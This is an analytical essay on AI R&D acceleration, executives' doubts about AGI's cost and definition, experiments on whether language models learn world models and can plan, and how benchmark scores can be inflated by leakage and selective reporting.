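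On the question that matters most to Erdil, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Readers have to take this largely on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), known as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

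The result still surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasters whose long timelines assumed no acceleration by now should shorten them.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's pace. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

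1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and more training compute is the other. If compute grows at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast.
2. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, the necessary speed-up might be about ten times.

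Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. On these assumptions, a tenfold gain in labor has only doubled the pace of progress, so scarce compute already holds research back a great deal, as Erdil's argument implies. Cotra concludes, more alarmingly, that better models could speed up the researchers further and the gains could compound rapidly. A simple extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year.

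Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, which Tadepalli disputes. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, labor accounts for 55% of the gain if labor and experiment compute grow by the same factor. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI labor, and Tadepalli also puts the share below half.

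This matters for Erdil's forecast because a software-only runaway has to continue without more chips. If extra chips produced much of Anthropic's acceleration, the acceleration will last only as long as the company can keep adding chips or moving them from other uses, such as serving customers. Public data cannot settle whether they did, since Tadepalli infers the extra compute from the company's incentives.

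The heaviest users of coding agents among OpenAI's researchers, the top 10%, went from spending about $1,000 a day on them in early summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August, according to Patel. This spending reflects how much the researchers use AI but doesn't measure how much they benefit. OpenAI's other figures show that AI's research abilities are uneven. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the company reported in November that agents could complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Agents also succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI said people were still central to AI development. Under Tadepalli's model, the tasks agents fail at would limit the benefit from those they can do.

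Google DeepMind, where Erdil works, also credits AI with some of its recent progress. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities in an interview published on November 29, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker effect than Erdil's runaway. AI could help in all these ways without starting a runaway if researchers still had to wait for chips to test their ideas.

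## The view of executives who doubt AGI as a goal or a forecast

The executives who play down AGI talk more about what it would cost and what customers would get from it than about how a machine could learn. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Arvind Krishna of IBM have made the fullest arguments, and Sundar Pichai of Google has made a milder one.

### Growth of 10% a year as the test

In *Satya Nadella*, from February 2025, Patel pointed out to Nadella that Microsoft's AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, would reach $130 billion in about four years at the same growth rate, and asked what the company would do with that much AI. Nadella answered that the whole economy had to grow first. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI includes terms that end when OpenAI declares AGI. Nadella called such declarations "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%". In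 the same answer he mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for developed countries, which he said were growing at about 2%.

An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth, in 14 at 5%, and in a little over seven at 10%. Patel put the world economy at about $100 trillion, so growth of 10% would add $10 trillion in the first year. Nadella compared such growth to the Industrial Revolution. But Karpathy says economies have grown by roughly 2% a year for centuries, a period that includes the Industrial Revolution, so 10% would be a much sharper break.

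Patel doubted that the economy could grow so fast without something like AGI, because the extra output would soon be comparable to all human wages, which he put at about $60 trillion a year. If he is right, passing the test would be strong evidence that AGI had arrived. But because capable AI raises output only after people put it to use, failing the test would be much weaker evidence against AGI's arrival.

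Nadella expects that to be slow. Before personal computers, a multinational company prepared its forecasts by fax and interoffice memo and finished them perhaps just in time for the next quarter. Spreadsheets and email changed the whole process, and he thinks office work will need a similar reorganization around AI agents. He compares it to lean production, in which manufacturers steadily remove waste from an entire process. The law will slow things down too. It is based on people owning property and bearing liability, so a company can't deploy an agent unless somebody answers for what the agent does.

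A rough calculation shows how much the speed of adoption matters. Karpathy guessed that work someone could do from home makes up 10–20% of the economy. If it is 15%, and AI doubles the output of that work while everything else stays the same, total output rises by 15%. If every company adopts the technology in one year, the economy passes Nadella's test that year. If they take ten years to adopt the same technology, AI adds only about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth.

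IBM had such a delay itself. Krishna said in mid-2026 on the podcast Masters of Scale (*IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*) that IBM spent more on AI than it saved for the first six to twelve months. He said that after the second year it was getting back about ten times what it spent, and that he expected it to save more than $5 billion in the fourth year compared with 2022. He also said that about 80% of companies either get no return from AI or don't quite know what to do with it. The growth test is therefore a poor early warning, because the economy could grow at an ordinary rate for years after AI became able to do most work.

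Nadella has a separate objection to the concept of AGI. He said he had "a problem with the definitions", although Patel's summary of the episode describes him as not believing in AGI. Patel had asked whether something would automate all the work anyone can do on a computer, and Nadella replied that this kind of work keeps changing. If an agent sorts his email, for example, his job becomes reviewing the three drafts it picks out. He said "there will be a third thing" for him to do if AI learns to review them too.

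This is a good argument against defining AGI by today's list of jobs, but it gives no reason to think people would stay better than AI at the newest tasks. A system that could learn each new task as fast as people do would take over the third thing too. Patel made a similar point about horses, which are still useful on some terrain but no longer fill the streets.

### Krishna on the odds of AGI

Krishna put the chance that known methods will lead to AGI at "0 to 1 percent" in *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans*, a *Decoder* interview published in early December 2025. He thinks language models are here to stay, but they are statistical, and he believes AGI will also need something deterministic, which he described as "hard knowledge that people have spent thousands of years discovering". Even if researchers combined the two, he would say only "maybe" to reaching AGI.

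He expects the next important method to come from universities and noted that in 2016 nobody could have predicted today's language models. By the same reasoning, nobody can rule out another surprise soon. His estimate has no date and covers only known methods, so a new method could produce AGI within a few years without proving him wrong.

Krishna's 1% estimate also depends on what counts as known technology. Developers already connect language models to proof checkers, databases and ordinary software, all of which are deterministic. If Krishna means this combination, the industry has already started on it, and 1% looks too low. He may mean a deeper combination, but he has not explained what it would look like.

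### The cost of 100 gigawatts

Krishna's other argument does not depend on how AI works. Builders measure data centers by the electrical power they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In the *Decoder* interview he calculated as follows:

1. Filling a one-gigawatt data center costs about $80 billion.
2. A company that commits to 20–30 gigawatts will therefore spend about $1.5 trillion.
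3. Companies pursuing AGI have announced about 100 gigawatts in total, which comes to $8 trillion.
4. The interest on $8 trillion takes about $800 billion of profit a year.

He saw "no way" to get a return on that, and said the owners would have to throw the equipment away and replace it after five years.

The second step is slightly wrong, because 20–30 gigawatts at $80 billion each would cost $1.6–2.4 trillion. The fourth step assumes an interest rate of 10%, which is more than a large, profitable company normally pays to borrow, though its shareholders may want a return of that size. The cost per gigawatt is also open to dispute. Prickett Morgan (2025), in *IBM's CEO Says GenAI Is Great For Enterprise*, had heard a figure of $50 billion and suggested that Krishna's might include electricity over the life of the chips.

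Lower interest rates would not help the builders much, because interest costs them less than replacing equipment. If the equipment lasts five years, replacing $8 trillion of it costs $1.6 trillion a year. Companies subtract that cost before they report a profit, so Krishna's $800 billion for interest is an additional cost. The table adds the two costs for 100 gigawatts, assuming the owners keep replacing equipment and never pay down the debt.

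| Cost per gigawatt | Interest rate | Equipment life | Interest per year | Replacement per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | 10% | 5 years | $0.8 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| $80 billion | 5% | 5 years | $0.4 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| $50 billion | 10% | 5 years | $0.5 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $50 billion | 5% | 10 years | $0.25 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $0.75 trillion |

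Staff costs are extra, and so is electricity unless the cost per gigawatt already includes it. Krishna repeated the argument to Masters of Scale in mid-2026 with larger numbers. He counted 125 gigawatts due within two to three years, at a total cost of $8–12 trillion. He said this would require close to $1 trillion of profit and, in the best case, $4 trillion of additional revenue, which implies a profit margin of about 25%.

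AI companies are nowhere near that. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Krishna's $4 trillion is almost 60 times as much. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue had been only $1.4 billion a year earlier, and it grew by about 47% in the latest quarter. At that rate, Anthropic alone would reach $4 trillion a year in less than three years. Its growth is slowing quickly, though, from about 144% the quarter before, and at 10% a quarter it would need more than ten years. Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million.

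Companies may never build all 125 gigawatts, which Krishna called "verbal promises". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *IBM CEO warns there's 'no way' hyperscalers like Google and Amazon*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the world's data centers were using about 55 gigawatts, of which AI used 14%, or less than 8 gigawatts. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $380 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and at that rate spending $8 trillion would take 21 years. But spending is rising fast. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend $175–185 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI search, latency and Google's $180bn bet*. If companies halt construction when customers stop buying, they will avoid much of the loss Krishna predicts.

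Nadella has argued for restraint in building capacity. Patel asked him why Microsoft was not spending $800 billion instead of $80 billion if it thought growth of 10% was possible. Nadella said that supply and demand had to match at some point, and that he used revenue from running models as a guide. He expected other companies to build too much, and looked forward to leasing their capacity cheaply in 2027 and 2028. Later in 2025 he warned that a company whose infrastructure suits only one model design is "one tweak away" from wasting it, as quoted in *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* (2025).

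So far there has been a shortage, not a glut. Krishna told Masters of Scale that the hourly price of AI chips had doubled in six months, and Pichai described Google as "supply-constrained". In July 2026 Krishna admitted to investors that IBM had underestimated how far customers would shift their spending to servers, storage and memory for AI. Many large deals did not close on time, and IBM's shares fell 25%, according to Prokerala's *IBM CEO admits AI infrastructure spending hit harder than expected*. Strong demand for the equipment does not prove that it will pay for itself.

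In November 2026, Krishna was urging companies not to ration AI. In *IBM CEO* (Krishna, 2026), he expected the world to spend more on running AI than on training it that year, for the first time. Data centers need the revenue from running AI. But he also explained how customers could spend less, partly by using software that IBM sells. IBM got seven times as much work from the same hardware by reusing text that its models had already read and making other improvements.

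In one hardware-design task, IBM compared a leading proprietary model with an open-weight one, which a company can run on its own computers. The open-weight model produced a 52-fold speedup for $26, and the proprietary model produced a 204-fold speedup for $299. Krishna recommends the cheap model for exploring hundreds of early designs and the expensive one for the final version. If many customers do the same, data centers will earn less per task and need far more tasks to break even. Nadella thinks lower prices will create that demand, as they did when companies began renting cloud servers instead of buying their own.

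### Pichai on uneven abilities

Pichai is skeptical mainly about the label "AGI". In June 2025, he used the phrase "artificial jagged intelligence" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*) to describe systems that are very good at some things and surprisingly bad at others. Uneven abilities make it hard to say when AGI has arrived, because a system may be far ahead of people in one field and still behind them in another.

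In May 2026, Pichai told *Decoder* that he and Hassabis define AGI the same way. According to PPC Land's *Pichai on Google Zero, AGI timeline* (2026), he would not name a year but mentioned three to five years as a rough range that people in the industry discuss. He said that in three years it would not matter whether anyone called the systems AGI, because they would be "very, very powerful" and people had to prepare for them.

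Pichai saw no reason to expect progress to level off, although machines had not yet made truly new discoveries without human prompting. He compared the transformer to the von Neumann architecture, the basic design of modern computers, which has lasted for decades while almost everything that runs on it has changed. He shares Nadella's lack of interest in declaring AGI, but not Krishna's doubts about language models.

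### Whether AGI is far off, worth pursuing or profitable

The claims that AGI is far off, that it is not worth aiming at and that it will not be profitable do not follow from one another, although people often treat them as one position.

A distant goal can still be worth pursuing. Microsoft has worked on quantum computing for 30 years, and Nadella told Patel that the company funds basic research knowing that most of it will not pay off on any definite timeline. Work toward a distant goal can also make money along the way. Krishna expects language models to bring businesses trillions of dollars in productivity gains even if they never lead to AGI.

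Investors can also lose money on a technology that arrives on time. When Patel brought up railway construction, Nadella said "there was a lot of money lost", yet the railways were still useful. If several companies reached AGI together, competition could push prices close to cost. Krishna already expects AI models to become commodities, with room for perhaps three or four of the dozen developers now competing. Most of the benefit would then go to the businesses that use AI, as Nadella expects, and AGI could be well worth building even if its investors lost money.

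Someone who thinks AGI is a bad goal may still expect it to arrive soon and be profitable. Prickett Morgan thinks AGI would probably lead to machines having the same rights as people, and he asks whether people really want to create such machines. That question is more pressing if AGI is near and profitable.

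## Whether language models have world models and can plan

Experiments can test two of LeCun's claims about language models. One is that learning to predict text does not produce a usable world model, and the other is that a system trained this way cannot plan.

Evidence against the claim that language models lack world models would be an internal state that tracks the world and that the model uses, together with predictions that stay accurate when the situation differs from the training data. Evidence against the claim that they cannot plan would be plans that succeed on unfamiliar problems. Correct answers on familiar problems are not enough. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all the columns are full. A program that picks columns at random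 and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

### A game board inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes color. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as A4 or H6, not the rules or the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

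To look for the board, they trained a second, smaller network called a probe. It takes the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, or about one per board. On an untrained model, the same kind of probe was wrong on about 26%.

A probe may find information that the model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, for example from white to black. The model's predictions shifted toward the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so the model was using the information the probe had found.

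Later work strengthened the result. Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complex probe, but Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a very simple one works if it labels each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game for *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

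The training data made a large difference. A second Othello model, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, predicted illegal moves 5% of the time. Vafa and colleagues found that this model often treated two openings that lead to the same board as if they led to different boards, and that it failed as soon as they forced it to make unusual moves. The model trained on random games passed both tests almost perfectly. Experts play only a small share of the legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules.

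### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa and colleagues ran a larger test with taxi trips in Manhattan. They turned each trip into an origin, a destination and a list of directions, and trained models to predict the next turn. The models never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with random variations to imitate traffic, and one from random walks through the city.

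On trips without detours, the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time. The researchers then added detours by replacing some of a model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The table gives the share of trips that were still valid.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
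| Shortest routes with variations | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest routes average about 38 turns, so if 1% of turns are detours, about a third of trips contain at least one. About a third of trips failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail. The random-walk model performed well until most of its turns were detours, but Vafa and colleagues concluded that it was still far from recovering the true map. The map they drew from its routes had some streets running in impossible directions and others passing over nearby streets like flyovers.

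*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found an accurate map inside the same random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, the model's activations showed with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. When the researchers edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection, the model's next move was correct for the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections.

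Another of their experiments comes close to testing for a world model in LeCun's sense, one that predicts the result of an action. They inserted the representation of one intersection, gave the model a direction to turn, and measured which intersection's representation grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%.

The strange streets appeared because the model sometimes lost track of its position, even though its internal map was good. It stores about 4,500 intersections in activations of only 1,600 numbers, so their representations overlap. On long trips far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of ordinary trips without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. With detours, success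 rose only from 63% to 72%, so the model had other weaknesses too.

The two models trained on shortest routes did lack a good map. The same method could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other. All three models learned by next-token prediction, so whether that training produces a map depends largely on the data.

Beckmann and colleagues also tested a training method that resembles LeCun's proposal. The method, from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) by Jayden Teoh and colleagues, has a model predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Of two random-walk models of the same size, the one trained this way had a better map, from which a probe could recover 95% of streets, compared with 82% for the other model. But it completed 78.5% of trips with detours, hardly more than the other model's 77.5%.

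### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Physics is a harder test than a street map, which has a limited number of positions, because a physical law has to apply to cases that nobody has listed. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

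The researchers then checked whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They trained it further on examples of the force and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), leaves out distance. Given the true masses, positions and velocities, a simple method recovered the correct law every time.

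Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the study had turned positions into tokens. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated codes, so the model had to learn which positions were close together, and did so poorly. Liu and colleagues instead used plain coordinates and added noise during training to make the model more robust. A model given the last 100 positions then learned the measurements of the ellipse, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton. A model given only the last two positions came to represent the force almost exactly.

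The second model had an advantage, because calculating the next position with Newton's laws requires exactly two successive positions. It was also less accurate over long periods than the model that fitted ellipses. Training for accurate prediction therefore favors the ellipse, which works well until something like a passing star disturbs the orbit. This supports the skeptics' view that a system can predict very well without finding the underlying cause.

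The Othello, taxi and orbit models are small networks that researchers each built for one purpose. There is less evidence about commercial language models. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, without explaining what the ten numbers were. Most of the models' estimates of the other forces were poor, although Newton's law appears many times in the text they learned from. The test covered only five solar systems, and developers have since released several stronger models.

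The taxi study found a similar result for GPT-4, which solved every complete puzzle about how three people were seated but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a test of consistency. When two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 should have accepted the same further clues in both cases.

### PlanBench and the first reasoning models

Planning is easier to test in commercial models, because a program can check whether a plan works without examining the network. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and colleagues created *PlanBench* (2022) to test planning this way. Its best-known tasks come from Blocksworld, in which the model must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. A disguised version changes the names of objects and actions, which makes no difference to ordinary planning software.

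The tasks are small, with at most five blocks, and none needs more than 16 steps. Language models of the time still could not solve them reliably, and failed almost completely when the names were disguised. Kambhampati's group concluded that the models were matching familiar patterns instead of working out the effects of actions.

In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the group tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that writes out long intermediate steps before answering. o1 planned much better than earlier models, but reasoning models cost far more to run than planning software and did not perform as well.

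### Apple's Tower of Hanoi test

The best-known criticism of reasoning models came from six researchers at Apple, one of them an intern. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that the models' accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size.

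In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player must move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then put the others back on top. Each added disk therefore doubles the length of the shortest solution and adds one move, so n disks take 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move, which meant at least 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for 15.

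Critics objected that long answers would not fit within the token limit. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates ten tokens per move, so a solution for 15 disks takes about 328,000 tokens, five times the 64,000 that Apple allowed. At that rate, the largest puzzle whose solution fits has 12 disks. Apple removed the larger puzzles from a revised version of its paper.

This objection doesn't explain the main result, because the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the solution takes at most about 2,600 tokens. The critics also considered a model that writes out the full list of moves again after each step, which would take about 5m² tokens for m moves, or about 81,000 for seven disks. That would explain the failure, but the models do not seem to work this way. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test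 with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached it. Shojaee and colleagues also report that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

A sudden fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of a breakdown in reasoning than it looks. By LeCun's formula for compounding errors, a model that gets 0.5% of moves wrong would solve 86% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with eight and fewer than 1% with ten. Two other findings are harder to explain by occasional mistakes. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, their reasoning got shorter, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the correct procedure also did not improve their results.

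The critics were right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Apple had counted failures on these unsolvable versions too. It left them out of the revised paper and noted that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, although three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

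The models also had no access to tools. A coding agent could solve the Tower of Hanoi with a few lines of code, which is all most users would need. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to measure reasoning, and that a model unable to follow a procedure might also use tools unreliably on harder problems. That was a reasonable concern about the models of early 2025.

### Current models compared with planning software

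Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp ran a much harder version of the PlanBench experiment in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), and later added models released in 2026. They created 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers gave Scorpion Maidu, a planner that had won a category of the 2023 International Planning Competition, up to 30 minutes per task.

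| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

When every name was replaced with a random string, DeepSeek-R1 solved about 40% fewer tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the eight kinds of task despite the random strings, including the box-pushing game Sokoban, so memory may have helped it on those. On the four kinds it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with the original names.

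The researchers did not repeat Apple's Tower of Hanoi test, but GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for controlling elevators. That is far longer than the solutions at which models began to fail in Apple's test, where eight disks need only 255 moves. To have an even chance of getting a 1,729-step plan right, a model can make only about one uncorrected error per 2,500 steps. GPT-5's usual error rate may be higher, because elevator plans are repetitive and this was its longest success. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors always ruin long answers.

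Planning software still has some advantages. It usually solves a task within seconds on one ordinary processor, while the language models need large clusters of specialized chips. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, and Gemini solved 16. The test accepted any valid plan, but finding the shortest plan is harder. Corrêa and colleagues say planning software is still clearly better at that.

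The larger limitation is that every task came with a complete description of the objects, the actions and their effects, so the model had to use a world model that someone else had written. In real work, an agent often has to discover how things behave first. There is some evidence that models can do this too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and wrote them down as compact symbolic models.

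### Robots with and without language models

LeCun's alternative should meet the same standard, and it has an advantage because its designers deliberately build in a world model. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) is the main test so far. The researchers first trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. They then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a version that also takes a robot's actions as input.

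This version could control robot arms in two laboratories. Given a picture of the desired result, it searched for actions whose predicted outcome matched the picture, and it picked up objects and put them down elsewhere. The survey *World Models* (2026) emphasizes that it did this without rewards or training on the particular task. This is good evidence that a world model learned mostly from watching can support planning in a new place.

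The tasks were short, however, and someone had to give the system a picture of the goal. They did not test planning at several levels of detail, which LeCun considers essential. The system also learned slowly by LeCun's own comparison with children. A million hours is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and a four-year-old can do far more than move objects around a table. Balestriero and LeCun's later JEPA study concerned text and images, so it adds no evidence about robots.

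Other developers use language models to control robots. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, started as a model trained on text and images from the web. Its developers then trained it on robot data to write arm movements as tokens, the same way it writes words. It could follow written instructions about objects that were not in the robot data, which means some of what it had learned from the web was useful for physical tasks. But RT-2 chooses its movements directly, without a separate step that predicts their results, so its success is weaker evidence of a world model than V-JEPA 2's.

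LeCun has often said that the best AI systems are less intelligent than a house cat. This no longer makes much sense as an overall ranking, because no cat can plan 1,729 steps ahead, and LeCun distrusts such rankings anyway, but it is still right about physical skill. A cat can walk into an unfamiliar room, judge whether a shelf will hold it, and jump, after far less experience than V-JEPA 2 had. Neither RT-2 nor V-JEPA 2 can do anything close to this, so the remark applies to present robots in general, including those built on LeCun's own approach.

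### The claims that survive

Next-token prediction can produce more than surface statistics, contrary to the strongest form of the "no world model" claim. The Othello model and the random-walk taxi model both learned an accurate representation of a world they were never shown, and editing that representation changed their behavior. Language models can also plan, at least when the rules are stated and any valid plan is acceptable.

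The evidence supports a narrower claim, that accurate prediction does not guarantee a good world model. The model trained on shortest routes gave excellent directions without learning the map, and the orbit model predicted planets' paths without learning about gravity. Even a model with a good map can fail to track its position on it. Commercial language models learn from much more varied data, which should help, but researchers have no complete map of the real world to compare with the models' internal representations. LeCun's doubts remain reasonable, especially about the physical world, although there is little evidence yet that a JEPA would do better.

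## Whether benchmark gains show general intelligence

Gemini recognized the game Sokoban even under random names, so part of its planning score may have come from memory. Every benchmark has some version of this problem. People use a system's score on a sample of tasks to judge how it would do on other tasks, but the score can rise for reasons unrelated to those other tasks.

### How a score can mislead

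The simplest way for a benchmark score to rise without any gain in ability is for test questions to leak into the training data. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a test, and its training data includes the answers to a fifth of the test. If it memorizes those answers and solves half of the remaining questions, it scores 60% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) instead of 50%.

Benchmark designers can prevent leaks by keeping the questions private, but developers can still train models on similar tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to coaching a student for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The model gets better at that kind of task, but its score suggests a wider improvement than it has made.

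Benchmarks also favor tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing code that must pass tests. These tasks suit reinforcement learning for the same reason, so benchmarks tend to measure AI on the tasks that developers can most easily train it to do. If a test counts only right answers, it rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as admitting ignorance.

Some benchmarks are badly made. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. Faults can raise scores, but they can also lower them, as Apple's unsolvable river-crossing puzzles did.

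### Llama 4 and the best of many versions

A company can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. The technology news site TNW reported in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version instead of the one it released. The dispute centered on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LeCun later said Meta had fudged the results. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 came out, so he was in a good position to know, although he now runs a company that promotes a different kind of AI.

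*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Cohere and elsewhere, reports that a handful of companies knew they could privately test versions of their models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and withdraw the ones that did badly. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Even if all the versions are equally good, their scores vary by chance, so the highest score is usually above what a single entry would get. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five averages 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 averages 1.9. In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 versions raised the top score by about 50 points. Arena scores work like chess ratings, and a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes. A company could therefore appear clearly ahead of an equally good competitor.

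Companies can choose among test conditions too. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that five scores had changed. An older OpenAI model's score on a cybersecurity test had doubled to 11.5%, a result from a reasoning setting customers can't buy. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" when a company repeats an evaluation under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was less suspicious and said that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch. Some of the edits also raised a competitor's scores.

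### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 so that memory and practice would help as little as possible. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, up to 30 cells on a side. A hidden rule, different for each puzzle, turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as objects and simple geometry. People take about 30 seconds to solve one.

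The puzzles stayed difficult for language models for about five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% by having a computer search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase" and said that everyone would have to update their intuitions about AI (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but the test used private ones.

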